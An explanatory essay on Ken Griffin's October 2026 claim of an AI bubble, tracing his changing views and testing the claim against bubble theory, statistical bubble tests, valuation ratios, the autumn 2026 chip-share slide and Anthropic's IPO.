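# Ken Griffin's claim that investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble

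## What did Ken Griffin say, and in what setting?

Ken Griffin is an American investor who founded the hedge fund Citadel and the trading firm Citadel Securities. On 20 October 2026, he told the financial news company Bloomberg that investors were "almost certainly" in an AI bubble. In a bubble, an asset's price is well above any reasonable estimate of what it will earn for its owners. Griffin added that American companies had been very uneven in getting value from AI models. He said firms looking at their bills from the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI now wanted to be sure of a gain in productivity.

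Nine months earlier Griffin had called AI "garbage", but by May he said it could do the work of people with doctorates. Over the year, he came to think more highly of the technology but grew more doubtful about the case for investing in it.

### The companies and what they sell

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sell access to AI models that write, answer questions, produce software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Consumers mostly pay a monthly subscription. Businesses often pay by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long, for both the text they send and the text the model produces. An AI agent, which plans a task and works through it in many steps, uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. A company that gives whole tasks to agents can therefore have a much larger bill than one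 whose staff use AI as a search engine.

The models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. Nvidia designs most of these chips. Many of them sit in data centres owned by the large cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle. These companies pay for chips and buildings up front, which accountants call capital spending, and most of them rent out part of their computing capacity, or compute.

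Businesses and consumers pay Anthropic and OpenAI, which pay the cloud companies for compute, and the cloud companies pay Nvidia and its suppliers. Share prices throughout this chain reflect investors' expectation that customers' payments will keep growing, so a remark about companies checking their AI bills is relevant to whether there is a bubble. Customers can also switch to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

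### The interview

Dani Burger of Bloomberg interviewed Griffin at the Future of Global Markets conference in New York, which his own firm hosts. The previous year's conference drew more than 300 senior people from asset managers, hedge funds, central banks and sovereign wealth funds, according to Citadel Securities' *Future of Global Markets 2025 Conference*. So Griffin was speaking to professional investors, many of them from the kind of institution that trades with Citadel Securities.

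Reports differ on how broad a bubble Griffin described. TechSpot's *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble* (2026) and Hedgeweek's *Citadel’s Ken Griffin warns AI is ‘almost certainly’ in a bubble* both draw on Bloomberg's report, and both put only the words "almost certainly" in quotation marks. They paraphrase the rest slightly differently, with TechSpot writing that investors are in the bubble and Hedgeweek that AI itself is. *Ken Griffin详解“AI大跌”* (龙), a Chinese article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports him as saying that there are almost certainly local bubbles at the moment, meaning that some parts of the market are overpriced. *“对冲基金界乔丹”：AI“几乎肯定”目前处于泡沫之中* (赵), on the same site, reports the claim without that limit.

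The difference affects how his claim could be tested. Local bubbles could mean that a few chip suppliers or private start-ups are badly overpriced while the rest of the market is priced about right. The version in the headlines is true only if a large part of AI investment is overpriced. Griffin's next recorded sentence fits either reading: "Any radical transformation of our economy is generally intertwined with a bubble." He also qualified the term, adding "if we want to use that word". The safest reading is that he was confident of overpricing somewhere in AI but left open how widespread it was. In the accounts of the interview, he does not name an overpriced company, a fair price or a date for a fall.

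His claim about customers is better documented. TechSpot quotes him as saying that corporate America had been "very uneven in its ability to extract value from its AI models". The wording suggests that the difficulty lies with the companies using the models, and "uneven" allows for some of them doing very well. According to 龙, he praised the firms that use AI well for quickly becoming good at getting the most from each dollar they spend on it. He said they work out which tasks justify the high price of a top model from OpenAI or Anthropic and which an open-weight model can do for very little. Business as a whole, he said, was looking at the bills and asking how to make sure that the productivity was really there.

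Griffin offered this as one of three reasons investors had become more careful. Chip shares had fallen sharply in the days before, and he attributed the change to people finally researching their investments after two years of buying almost anything with an AI theme.

Another of his reasons was the price of compute. An installed GPU costs little to run for one more hour, so its owner gains by renting it out even at a very low price. Griffin argued that if the supply of GPUs ever exceeded demand, rental prices would collapse, and so would the assumptions behind current investment. IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry* (2026) uses the English word "freefall" for the collapse. Burry, famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, endorsed the warning on X on 26 October, but IBTimes UK noted on 30 October that rental prices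 did not yet indicate an oversupply.

Griffin also doubted that owners of five- or six-year-old GPUs would still be able to charge high rents over the next five or six years, as they can now. As 龙 reports it, he said that investors were growing reluctant to value a chip's seventh, eighth and ninth years as highly as they had a year earlier. An investor who counts on nine equal years of rent and receives six loses a third of the expected income, or somewhat less in present value, because the lost years are the most distant. A small change in an asset's useful life, the number of years a company expects it to earn income, therefore moves the value of a data centre a good deal.

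The three worries reinforce one another. If customers economise, demand for compute grows more slowly, a surplus becomes more likely, and old chips lose their renters first.

Burger pressed Griffin on whether customers' efforts to trim their bills were in tension with Anthropic's spending plans. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Anthropic, then preparing to go public, could spend $750 billion on additional compute in the coming years. Griffin agreed that there was a tension and said everything would depend on whether Anthropic could make its models essential in every industry. He gave the example of drug companies, which would pay whatever it took for a model that really helped to cure cancer, though nobody yet knew whether that would happen.

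东方财富网's *对冲基金一哥：AI“几乎肯定”处于泡沫中* (2026), another Chinese report, states that Griffin was not urging investors to get out of the AI trade. He then discussed the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when fanciful businesses attracted money and failed, while the companies that survived became "the market leaders for decades to come". He regretted selling his Amazon shares. An investor who took the comparison seriously would have reason to own some AI companies but choose them very carefully.

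Griffin expected a "golden era for entrepreneurs", because AI lets small new firms do what once took a large staff. He saw the same change as a threat to established firms, and described their competitive moats, the advantages that keep rivals out, as being "filled in by bulldozers". He thought the danger to white-collar jobs was already visible, and gave translation as his example of a secure, well-paid occupation that AI would eliminate. According to 赵, he complained that the United States talks about retraining such workers but does nothing. He still thought that people would end up better off, and remarked that anyone would rather live in 2026 than in 1926.

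Griffin made an exception for his own business. He said that Citadel's work is research, and that finding an advantage over other investors still depends on human creativity and judgement. Citadel had given each of its stock researchers an AI assistant at the end of 2025, but Griffin warned against handing judgement over to it.

### His earlier statements

In March 2024, when AI shares had already risen a long way, Benzinga reported that Griffin was unsure whether some of them were merely frothy or close to a bubble, and that he was optimistic about Nvidia. He suggested that investors could either back the companies that were changing the future or buy into parts of the market where the ratio of prices to profits was closer to its historical level.

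By the autumn of 2025 he had settled on the dot-com comparison. According to investingLive's (2025) notes on a talk that September, he saw echoes of the dot-com bubble in AI and few job losses from AI so far. In early October, a year before the Burger interview, he discussed the comparison more fully with Bloomberg's Francine Lacqua at the same Citadel Securities conference. The transcript, Citadel Securities' *A Conversation with Ken Griffin* (2025), includes most of the points he would make in 2026 about winners and losers.

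His argument then was mainly about time. He said everyone could see that the personal computer would change the world, but the change had taken 50 years and was still under way. Leading figures in the market were promising that AI would deliver in three to five years, but Griffin said, "It could be 20 years. It could be 30 years." He said the industry would have to produce trillions of dollars of value. He recalled Lotus 1-2-3, a spreadsheet program that crushed its predecessor but vanished within a few years of the arrival of Microsoft's Excel, and the hundreds of online shops that lost out to Amazon and Walmart. He expected many AI companies to fail over the next couple of years.

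Griffin came close to calling AI a bubble on that occasion, but did not. He said the market was "deep in a bull market" and full of people afraid of missing out. He also reminded the audience that in 1987 American shares lost almost a quarter of their value in one day without any obvious trigger.

Griffin made the "garbage" remark at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Billionaire Ken Griffin used to dismiss AI as ‘garbage’*, he told a panel that AI might look impressive on the surface but that beneath it "it's all garbage". He was judging how well the technology stood up to close inspection, not share prices. Later articles have shortened the remark to say that AI is garbage, which obscures what he meant. Lichtenberg also reports that he dismissed a forecast that half of all entry-level jobs would vanish within five years as hype meant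 to justify spending on data centres. That report rests on other people's LinkedIn comments, so it deserves less weight.

Four months later he had reversed himself. At Stanford's business school in May, he said he had gone home one Friday "fairly depressed" after seeing what AI agents were doing inside Citadel. He said the agents were finishing in hours or days research that normally took people with master's degrees and doctorates in finance weeks or months. He put the productivity gain in software engineering much lower, at 15% to 25%.

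Reports in July gave more detail from a conversation Griffin had held on 2 June at a Goldman Sachs event. One of his staff had built an agent that reads an academic finance paper, repeats its analysis, checks the published result and then tests whether the finding holds on data the original researchers did not use. This takes an expert six to eight weeks. *Ken Griffin says everyone is misinterpreting the AI revolution* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the agent took two to three hours per paper. Griffin said that Citadel had not cut any jobs as a result, because its researchers had a long list of other problems to work on. That explains how he can believe both that AI does doctoral-level work and that Citadel's jobs are safe, at least while that list stays long.

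He used the same occasion to mock other companies' claims. At a dinner about two years earlier, several chief executives had enthused about how AI was transforming their businesses, and he had asked each for an example. He heard four or five impressive stories, and "not one involved AI". The gains came from older methods such as machine learning on narrow tasks, optimisation and digitisation. In May, Lichtenberg had reported a similar anecdote from another conference, but as though the answers had impressed Griffin; the June telling has the opposite point. Griffin's doubts about what large companies get out of AI go back well before October 2026.

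In the June conversation, Griffin also said he expected AI to destroy some companies' moats while the cost of using it gave others a deep one, according to the summary in Goldman Sachs' *Citadel's Ken Griffin on AI, US-China Tensions, and US Data Centers* (2026). Lyudvig (2026), in *Citadel's Ken Griffin*, likewise reported his view that compute was becoming a critical competitive advantage. Compute protects its owners only while it is scarce and expensive. In his later warning about GPUs, in October, he asked what would happen if it became abundant. The two positions are compatible, since one describes present conditions and the other a possible future, but an investor who acted on the first could lose heavily if compute became abundant.

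Between 2024 and October 2026, Griffin's estimate of what AI can do changed the most, going from "garbage" to doctoral-level research in about four months. His view of jobs followed, from expecting few losses in 2025 to describing a threat he could see playing out. On the bubble, he went from not knowing whether there was one, to comparing AI with the dot-com years, to near certainty. His worries about GPU rents and the useful life of chips appear to be new in October 2026. He still believes AI will eventually transform the economy, and he still expects many of today's companies to fail along the way.

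Griffin changed his mind because of the experience of one firm, Citadel, which is unusual in having a large budget, highly trained staff and work that a computer can check. His change of mind is good evidence that AI can be very valuable to a company like Citadel, but much weaker evidence about a typical American employer. His complaint that results are uneven is what one would expect from someone who had seen some of the best results at first hand.

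### Griffin's two firms and their interests

The hedge fund Citadel and Citadel Securities are separate businesses, though reports of the interview often use just the name "Citadel". Jim Esposito, the president of Citadel Securities, stressed in a conversation at the Hoover Institution that he had nothing to do with the hedge fund.

Citadel, the hedge fund, invests about $77 billion for its clients, according to 赵. Tully (2026), in *Ken Griffin wants to reshape Miami*, ranks it among the largest and most profitable hedge funds in the world. A hedge fund can profit from falling prices as well as rising ones. To bet on a fall, it can sell short, which means it borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less before returning them. A drop in AI shares could therefore make Citadel money or cost it money, depending on its bets at the time.

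Citadel Securities is a market maker, which means it stands ready to buy and sell shares and bonds and earns the small gap between its buying and selling prices. If it buys a share at $99.99 and sells it at $100.01, it keeps two cents. Its income depends mostly on how much people trade, and less on whether prices rise or fall. Trading usually surges when prices fall sharply or when a large company lists its shares, as Anthropic was preparing to do. A long slump that drove small investors out of the market would hurt its income. Griffin said in 2025 that Citadel Securities has a small number of outside shareholders, so he is not the only person with money at stake.

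Public disclosures do not show whether Griffin's firms would gain from a rise or a fall in AI shares. American rules require large investment managers to list their holdings of US-listed shares every quarter, but the lists leave out short positions and appear weeks after the quarter ends. A fund could report a large holding in Nvidia and still gain if the price fell. A market maker's list is even harder to interpret because it includes shares that the firm holds only briefly to serve its customers. The lists also leave out stakes in private companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI both were when Griffin spoke. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, described him in October 2025 as a detached observer, on the grounds that Citadel, unlike the rival trading firm Jane Street, had no exposure to the AI developers. That source is informal, and its statement was a year old by the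 time of the Burger interview.

Griffin also has an interest as a customer. Citadel runs AI agents and gives its stock researchers AI assistants. A collapse in the price of compute would badly hurt data centre owners, but it would probably make Citadel's research cheaper.

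## What is a bubble, and can anyone recognise one before it bursts?

Griffin's claim compares prices with value, so testing it requires a measure of value that does not come from the price itself. Economists start from the payments that an asset will make to its owner. A future payment is worth less than the same payment today, because the owner has to wait for it and may never receive it. If investors require a return of 9% a year, $109 expected in a year's time is worth $100 now. The asset's fundamental value, V, is the sum of all its expected payments, each reduced in this way:

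V = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here D₁ is the payment investors expect next year, D₂ is the one they expect the year after, and r is the return they require. The bubble is the gap between the price and V. Nobody can observe V directly, so only a wide gap justifies the word "bubble".

### Why a high price proves little

If the payments grow at a constant rate g, each term in the sum is (1 + g)/(1 + r) times the one before, and a fair price reduces to

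P = D/(r − g)

where D is next year's payment. Take a share that will pay $1 next year, with r at 9%. If the payments grow by 5% a year, the fair price is 1/0.04, or $25. If they grow by 7%, it is 1/0.02, or $50. Two percentage points of growth double the value.

A share price of $50 may therefore be fair or twice the fair price, and it will take a long time to tell which from the company's results. After five years of growth the annual payment is $1.28 in the slow case and $1.40 in the fast one, and one good or bad year could easily produce a difference of that size. In the fast case, 83% of the $50 comes from payments more than ten years away.

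A crash does not prove there was a bubble either. Suppose investors think 5% and 7% are equally likely and pay $37.50, the average of the two values. When they learn the true rate, the price will move by a third, up to $50 or down to $25. If it falls, people will say there was a bubble, although the buyers paid a sensible price given what they knew.

Real companies cannot outgrow the economy for ever, so analysts usually assume some years of fast growth followed by slower growth. This makes the arithmetic less extreme, but it has the same weakness. A price can still look absurdly high. At $100, the share in the example needs growth of 8% a year for ever, and a sceptic can reasonably ask where that growth would come from.

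### Why people pay too much, and why others let them

People may buy a share they know is overpriced if they expect to sell it for more. Suppose a share worth $25 sells for $35. The extra $10 will never earn a dividend, so a buyer who requires a 9% annual return will pay it only if they expect it to become $10.90 within a year. The next buyer makes the same calculation. Economists call this a rational bubble, because each buyer acts sensibly given what they expect others to pay. *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2013) models the price as the sum of discounted payments plus a bubble term that must grow, on average, at the rate of return.

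If buyers know that the bubble may burst, it has to grow faster still. With a 20% chance of bursting in any year, a bubble that survives must grow by 36% a year to give buyers their 9% on average (1.09/0.8 = 1.36). It has about an even chance of lasting three years, and if it does, the $10 will have grown to $25. The share price rises faster and faster as the bubble makes up more of it.

Few economists think this is a complete explanation. Greenwood, Shleifer and You write in *Bubbles for Fama* (2017) that recent evidence "has not been kind" to theories of rational bubbles, and cite tests on housing markets. They find their own results more consistent with another account, in which investors expect past gains to continue, so the more a price rises, the further it moves from value.

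Investors who sell an overpriced share short may go broke before its price falls. American computer hardware shares had at least doubled in the two years to March 1999. According to *Bubbles for Fama*, they rose another 113% over the next 17 months, then fell to 32% below their March 1999 level within two years of that date. Someone who sold $100 of them short at the start would have been $113 down at the peak. The lender of the shares would have demanded more cash as the price rose, and a fund's clients might have withdrawn their money. A hedge fund manager can therefore believe that AI shares are overpriced and still have good reason not to bet against them.

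### Fama's objection

Eugene Fama, a Chicago economist, is best known for the view that market prices reflect the available information. In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline" and called the term "treacherous". By his definition, a bubble exists only if someone can predict that prices will fall, and in 2016 he said that every statistical attempt to do so had failed.

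A radio report carried by WNIN (2013) contrasted Fama's view with that of Robert Shiller, the Yale economist who shared that year's Nobel prize with him and had warned of both the dot-com and housing bubbles. Fama argued that if prices were clearly too high, investors would stop buying and the bubble would never grow large. Shiller's two successes did not impress him because, he said, journalists find somebody who predicted each crash and never check that person's other predictions. Fama said ten correct calls in a row would convince him, and Shiller thought he could probably manage that if he lived long enough.

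The danger of selling short can keep well-informed sceptics out of the market for years, which weakens Fama's first argument. His demand for a track record is harder to answer. Shiller warned about high American share prices in December 1996, but they doubled before they fell, so someone who sold then missed most of the boom. Griffin's statement is a single call, so even if AI shares crash next year, it will be hard to tell whether he was insightful or lucky.

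Fama's definition is also narrower than the ordinary one. Suppose the price of the earlier share, which trades at $50 but is worth only $25, drifts back to fundamental value over ten years. The value grows by 5% a year, so the two meet at about $41. The price has fallen by less than a fifth over the decade, without a crash. But the owner ends up with only about $53, including dividends, for an outlay of $50, so anyone who required 9% a year paid far too much. Greenwood and his co-authors note that Fama would not call such a slow correction a bubble.

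### What happened after earlier booms

Greenwood and colleagues took up Fama's challenge. They searched the monthly returns of 48 American industries from 1926 to 2014 for cases in which an industry's shares had gained at least 100% in two years and had also beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from a slump, they also required a gain of at least 50% over five years. They found 40 cases, of which 21 were followed by a crash, defined as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the following two years. They then repeated the analysis with larger and smaller rises, and with industry sectors in other countries since 1985.

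| Rise over two years, in itself and relative to the market | US industries that crashed within two years | Sectors abroad that crashed within two years |
|---|---|---|
| No condition (any industry, any month) | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% (21 of 40) | 50% (53 of 107) |
| At least 150% | 80% (12 of 15) | 67% (of 51) |

A steep rise is therefore a warning, without a matching increase in the chance of a further boom. Only 18% of the American industries that had doubled went on to beat Treasury bills by another 40% in the next two years.

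Fama was largely right about average returns, though. The 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over two years, and the other 19 gained 46%. The average across all 40 was almost exactly zero, the same as the wider market over those periods. Treasury bills did about ten percentage points better than either. The industries fell behind the market only after rises of 125% or more, and with so few cases that result could be chance. Some industries never crashed. American healthcare shares, for example, had doubled by April 1978, then rose another 70% in the next two years and another 124% in the two years after that.

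Timing the peak was the hardest part. In the cases that ended in a crash, prices peaked an average of six months after they had first doubled, and rose another 30% in between. The gap varied widely. German technology shares met the test 23 months before their peak in February 2000, while Swiss ones met it at their peak. The crashes were usually abrupt. In 17 of the 21 American ones, the industry lost at least a fifth of its value in a single month.

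The researchers also compared the booms that crashed with those that did not. The booms that crashed had rising volatility, more companies issuing new shares, larger gains among young firms, an expensive stock market overall, and a price rise that came mostly in the second of the two years. Heavy trading did not help to tell them apart. Sales growth did not help either in the American data, because sales grew fast in nearly all the booms. Rapid growth in the revenue of AI companies is therefore weak evidence that their shares are safe.

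Using these features, an investor could have beaten the market over two years or more, though hardly ever over one. "Bubbles for Fama" concludes that bubbles can be identified in advance even by Fama's standard. The evidence is weaker than 40 cases suggests, because four of the industries belong to the boom of 1928–29 and several more to the dot-com boom, leaving far fewer separate episodes. The paper also tested 11 features, and only a few remain statistically significant after the strictest correction for testing so many. The crash rates are for whole industries and do not apply directly to a single company such as Nvidia, whose share price rose from about $18 to $147 between January 2023 and November 2024.

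### The test for explosive prices

Phillips and colleagues test for a bubble by looking at the shape of the price rise. A rational bubble has to keep growing in proportion to its own size, so the price should rise faster the higher it gets. Economists call such growth explosive.

1. Choose a series, such as the ratio of share prices to dividends in each month. Phillips and his co-authors used the S&P 500 index of large American companies from January 1871 to December 2010, which gave them 1,680 months.
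2. Take one stretch of the series and fit this equation to it: change this month = α + β × (last month's level) + (effects of recent changes) + random error. If β is zero, the level of the series says nothing about where it will go next, and economists call it a random walk. If β is negative, high values tend to fall back. If β is positive, growth is explosive. With β at 0.02 and α at zero, a ratio of 50 tends to rise by 1 in a month and a ratio of 100 by 2.
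3. Divide the estimate of β by its standard error, which measures how far chance alone could have shifted it. A large positive result points to explosive growth.
4. Repeat this for every possible start and end date, subject to a minimum length (36 months in the original study), and keep the largest result.
5. Simulate thousands of random walks that contain no bubble and put each through the same procedure. With 400 observations and a minimum stretch of 40, only 5% of them score above 2.21. A real series that scores higher is unlikely to be a random walk.
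6. To date a bubble, fix the end of the stretch at a particular month, try every allowed start date, and compare the largest result with that month's threshold. The bubble begins in the first month above the threshold and ends when the result drops back below it. This step uses no later data, so an analyst can run it as events unfold.

The variable start date matters because an earlier version of the test, which always began with the first observation, tended to miss a second bubble after the first had burst. On the S&P 500 data, the earlier version found only two episodes and missed the 2007–08 crisis. The newer version detected the boom before the 1929 crash, the rise of 1954, the months before October 1987, the dot-com bubble and the 2007–08 crisis. It also flagged the banking panic of 1907 and the crash of 1974, which were collapses rather than booms. A positive result therefore shows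 that prices moved unusually, but does not identify the cause.

The main difficulty is that fundamental value can grow explosively for a time. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that this is especially likely with young technologies. Phillips and his co-authors acknowledge that changes in the return investors require can have a similar effect.

### What the test shows for AI shares

Two of the test's inventors have applied it to the AI boom. *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) tested the Nasdaq market and Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, using data from January 2017 to January 2025. It found bubbles from December 2022 to January 2025 in the market as a whole and in every company except Apple. It also found bubbles in all seven companies between 2017 and 2021, mostly before the present AI boom. Their follow-up, *From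 Innovation to Speculation* (2026), again reported "clear signs of bubble exuberance" in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia.

In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on inflation-adjusted monthly prices of the Nasdaq index from January 1975 to December 2025. They found one explosive episode, from November 1999 to March 2000, and none during the AI boom. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the two teams' choices. Chen's team had 42 more years of data for comparison and tested stretches of at least 50 months, about twice as long as the bubble that Basele's team reported.

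Chen and his colleagues also doubt that the test is reliable while a major technology is spreading. They simulated a market with no bubble in which a new technology raises dividend growth for some years and then fades. The test should have given a false alarm in 5% of these simulations, but it gave one in 93% to 100%, depending on the price measure. To correct for this, they estimated how the Nasdaq had moved with technology investment, productivity and patents between 2006 and 2019, and used that relationship to predict its level from 2020 to 2025. Actual prices averaged about 17% below the prediction. When they applied the test to this gap, it scored −0.275, below the 1.810 needed for even weak evidence of a bubble. When they applied the same correction to the dot-com years, the test still detected a bubble from December 1999 to March 2000, but only barely.

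With the correction, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet no longer showed signs of a bubble. Tesla still did, and Apple did for the first time.

This is the best statistical evidence against Griffin, but the method treats spending on technology as part of fundamental value. Each extra 1% of spending adds about 2.1% to the predicted share price. If companies are building more AI capacity than customers will pay for, as Griffin fears, the excess spending has raised the estimate of fundamental value and hidden the bubble. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say their result does not rule out speculation. The result holds when they leave out technology investment, although a boom could also inflate patents and measured productivity. In a version with nine variables, the test gave weak evidence of a bubble.

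Standard tests can also give false alarms when technology shares become more volatile, because a burst of volatility can look like explosive growth. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) tested 12 large technology and chip companies for 2022 to 2026. An older test related to the Phillips test found bubbles in 11 of them. Their own version, which allows for changing volatility, found bubbles in six (Nvidia, Alphabet, Broadcom, Palantir, the chipmaker TSMC and the memory maker Micron) and none in the Nasdaq index. At the threshold they chose, about one company in ten would show a bubble by chance, so one of the six may be a false alarm.

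They date Alphabet's bubble from October 2025, TSMC's from September 2025 and Micron's from October 2025, and all three were still going when their data ended in 2026. They put Nvidia's between November 2023 and September 2024, although a chart in the same paper shows it running from January to August 2024. The Nvidia case also shows that, in this kind of work, a bubble can end without a crash. The share price had stopped accelerating, but in November 2024, two months after the supposed collapse, it was higher than at any time in the previous two years.

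Together, the studies offer more evidence of bubbles in chip companies and a few other firms than of one across the whole market. This is close to the narrower of the two reported versions of Griffin's claim. All the results that give dates end before October 2026, when he spoke.

### "Almost certainly" as a forecast

Most people would take "almost certainly" to mean a probability of at least 95%. Griffin applied it to whether investors are in a bubble now, which nobody can check directly. To score his claim, we would need a forecast that said which shares would fall, how far and by when, and he specified none of these.

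The definition of a crash in *Bubbles for Fama* can fill the gap. The group to track is the shares of the main AI chip companies and the large cloud companies, weighted by their market value on 20 October 2026. The forecast is that by 20 October 2028 this group will have fallen at least 40% from its highest level since the interview. On the historical record, 95% is a high probability for that forecast. One in five American industries that had risen by 150% did not crash within two years, nor did nearly half of those that had doubled. Past prices alone could not justify more than about 80%, so Griffin would need to base the rest of his confidence on what he knows about customers, chips and the AI companies' finances.

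If he meant only local bubbles, his forecast is too easy to meet. Among dozens of AI companies, at least one is likely to lose 40% of its value in two years whether or not there is a bubble. He would have to name the companies in advance for the result to count.

A crash before the deadline would support Griffin's claim but would not be enough to confirm it, because a war or a jump in interest rates can also bring down fairly priced shares. The case would be much stronger if the group were still below its October 2026 price in October 2031 and the companies' profits had fallen well short of investors' expectations.

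Two years without a crash would count against Griffin. Someone who was 95% sure of a crash would have given that outcome a 5% chance, while someone who thought a crash an even bet would have given it 50%. He could reply that the overpricing was correcting slowly, as with the $50 share that drifted down to $41. A longer test would allow for that. At a required return of 9% a year, $100 invested in the group on the day of the interview should grow to about $237 by October 2036, dividends included. If it has grown to roughly that much or more, the prices of October 2026 were not too high, and Griffin was wrong about the market as a whole.

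## How are AI companies valued, and what do other investors think?

Investors in 2026 cannot wait ten years to find out whether they are paying too much, so they compare prices with existing figures, mainly companies' profits. Sceptics often compare the resulting ratios with those of March 2000, when the dot-com boom peaked.

### Prices compared with profits

The most common valuation ratio divides a share's price by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next year. In March 2000 the S&P 500 traded at about 25 times expected profits. On 4 December 2026 it closed at 7,297, according to an Associated Press report in KTBB's *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks*. At the start of 2026, analysts forecast profits of a little over $300 per unit of the index for the year, and profits have generally been strong since, so the ratio in December was probably below 24. If forecasts for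 2027 are a fifth higher than those for 2026 were, it was about 20.

Profit forecasts tend to go wrong when a boom ends. Reported profits of S&P 500 companies roughly halved in 2001, so people who thought they were paying 25 times profits had paid a much higher multiple. The ratio of price to expected profits also doesn't account for interest rates. At 24 times profits, $100 of shares brings $4.17 of expected profit, while $100 in ten-year US government bonds paid $5.01 a year in early December. In March 2000, the shares brought about $4 and the bonds a little over $6. Profits can grow, unlike the interest on a bond, but shares needed less growth to beat bonds in 2026 than in 2000.

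Robert Shiller popularised the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, which doesn't rely on forecasts. It divides the price by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, which smooths out booms and recessions. The ratio was about 43 in March 2000 and about 40 at the end of 2025. The index has since risen by about 7%, and average profits have probably risen slightly more, which would put the ratio in the high thirties. Its weakness is that it makes fast-growing companies look expensive. Nvidia's profits were tiny ten years ago compared with today, so its ten-year average is a poor guide to what it will earn.

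Investors also watch how much of the S&P 500's value comes from its largest companies. The ten largest made up about 27% of the index in March 2000 and about 40% at the end of 2025. If ten companies that make up 40% of the index lose two-fifths of their value, the index falls by 16% even if every other stock holds steady. Something similar but milder happened on 4 December, when the index fell 1.5% although more of its stocks rose than fell.

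| Measure for the S&P 500 | March 2000 | Latest | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to expected profits | about 25 | 20 to 24 (estimate, December 2026) | forecasting errors and interest rates |
| Price to ten-year average profits | about 43 | high thirties (estimate, December 2026) | lasting changes in growth |
| Share of the ten largest companies | about 27% | about 40% (end of 2025) | whether their profits justify their size |

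Compared with 2000, the leading companies look cheaper than the index does. In October 2025, strategists at Goldman Sachs calculated that the seven largest technology companies traded at a median of 27 times expected profits, about half the ratio for the seven largest companies in the late 1990s. Nvidia ended 2025 at roughly 25 times expected profits, while Cisco, which supplied the equipment for the internet boom, traded at more than 100 times at its peak.

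But the boom itself raises the profits used in these ratios. Suppose a cloud company pays Nvidia $6 billion for chips that cost Nvidia $2 billion to supply. Nvidia records a $4 billion profit at once, while the cloud company spreads the $6 billion cost over six years, at $1 billion a year. Even if the chips earn nothing, the two companies' combined profits are $3 billion higher in the first year and $1 billion lower in each of the next five. While spending keeps growing, profits on new sales help offset the cost of earlier purchases. A ratio of 25 can therefore look moderate when profits are least likely to last.

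### The fall in chip shares

The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, closed at 13,217.82 on 6 October 2026, the day the S&P 500 reached its record. It then fell for eight trading days in a row, losing 15.7%, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). Ehsan (2026) called it the longest losing run for chip shares since 2008 in *Chip Stocks Just Fell 8 Days in a Row*. The S&P 500 lost only 1.6% between 6 October and 19 October, the day before Griffin spoke.

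Interest rates may account for part of the fall in chip shares. On 19 October the yield on ten-year government bonds was 5.15%, and EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026) linked the slide to the cost of financing AI. When bonds pay more, investors want higher returns from shares too, and the share prices of fast-growing companies fall most. In the earlier formula, raising the required return from 9% to 9.5% cuts the fair price of a share with 5% growth by 11% and that of a share with 7% growth by 20%, so chip shares could fall like this without a bubble.

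Interest rates explain the later falls much less well. EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026) shows that the chip index dropped 6.7% on 22 October as investors questioned the payoff from AI spending, even though bond yields fell that day. Bond yields fell again on 20 November, but the chip index lost another 10.7% and the S&P 500 lost 3.7%, which left the S&P 500 more than 10% below its record. Investors must have expected less profit from AI or become less willing to bear the risk of owning AI stocks.

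Some of that risk had little to do with customers. *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026), an Associated Press report published by NPR, mentioned doubts about AI spending, but also the midterm elections, in which candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction won seats. Nvidia's shares had lost more than a quarter of their value since a scandal earlier that month over its chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom the company removed and later reinstated. By December he was under scrutiny because some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had ended up in China.

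Prices then recovered, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) put the S&P 500 at 7,404 on 1 December. Three days later AI shares fell again, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter. Nvidia lost 7.8% that day and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost 12.2%. The S&P 500 was then about 5% below its level two days after Griffin's interview, a far smaller fall than Greenwood and colleagues' definition of a crash requires.

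### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic went public this fall. Global Rift's blog post *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) says that the company priced its shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, and that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the same total, a record that beat the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The Associated Press confirms the $83 price and reports that the shares fell 9.1% to $88.30 on the second day, which implies a first-day close of about $97.

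| Time | Share price | Value of the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Offer, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.50 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.02 trillion |
| Peak, 19 November | $115.10 | $2.08 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.76 trillion |
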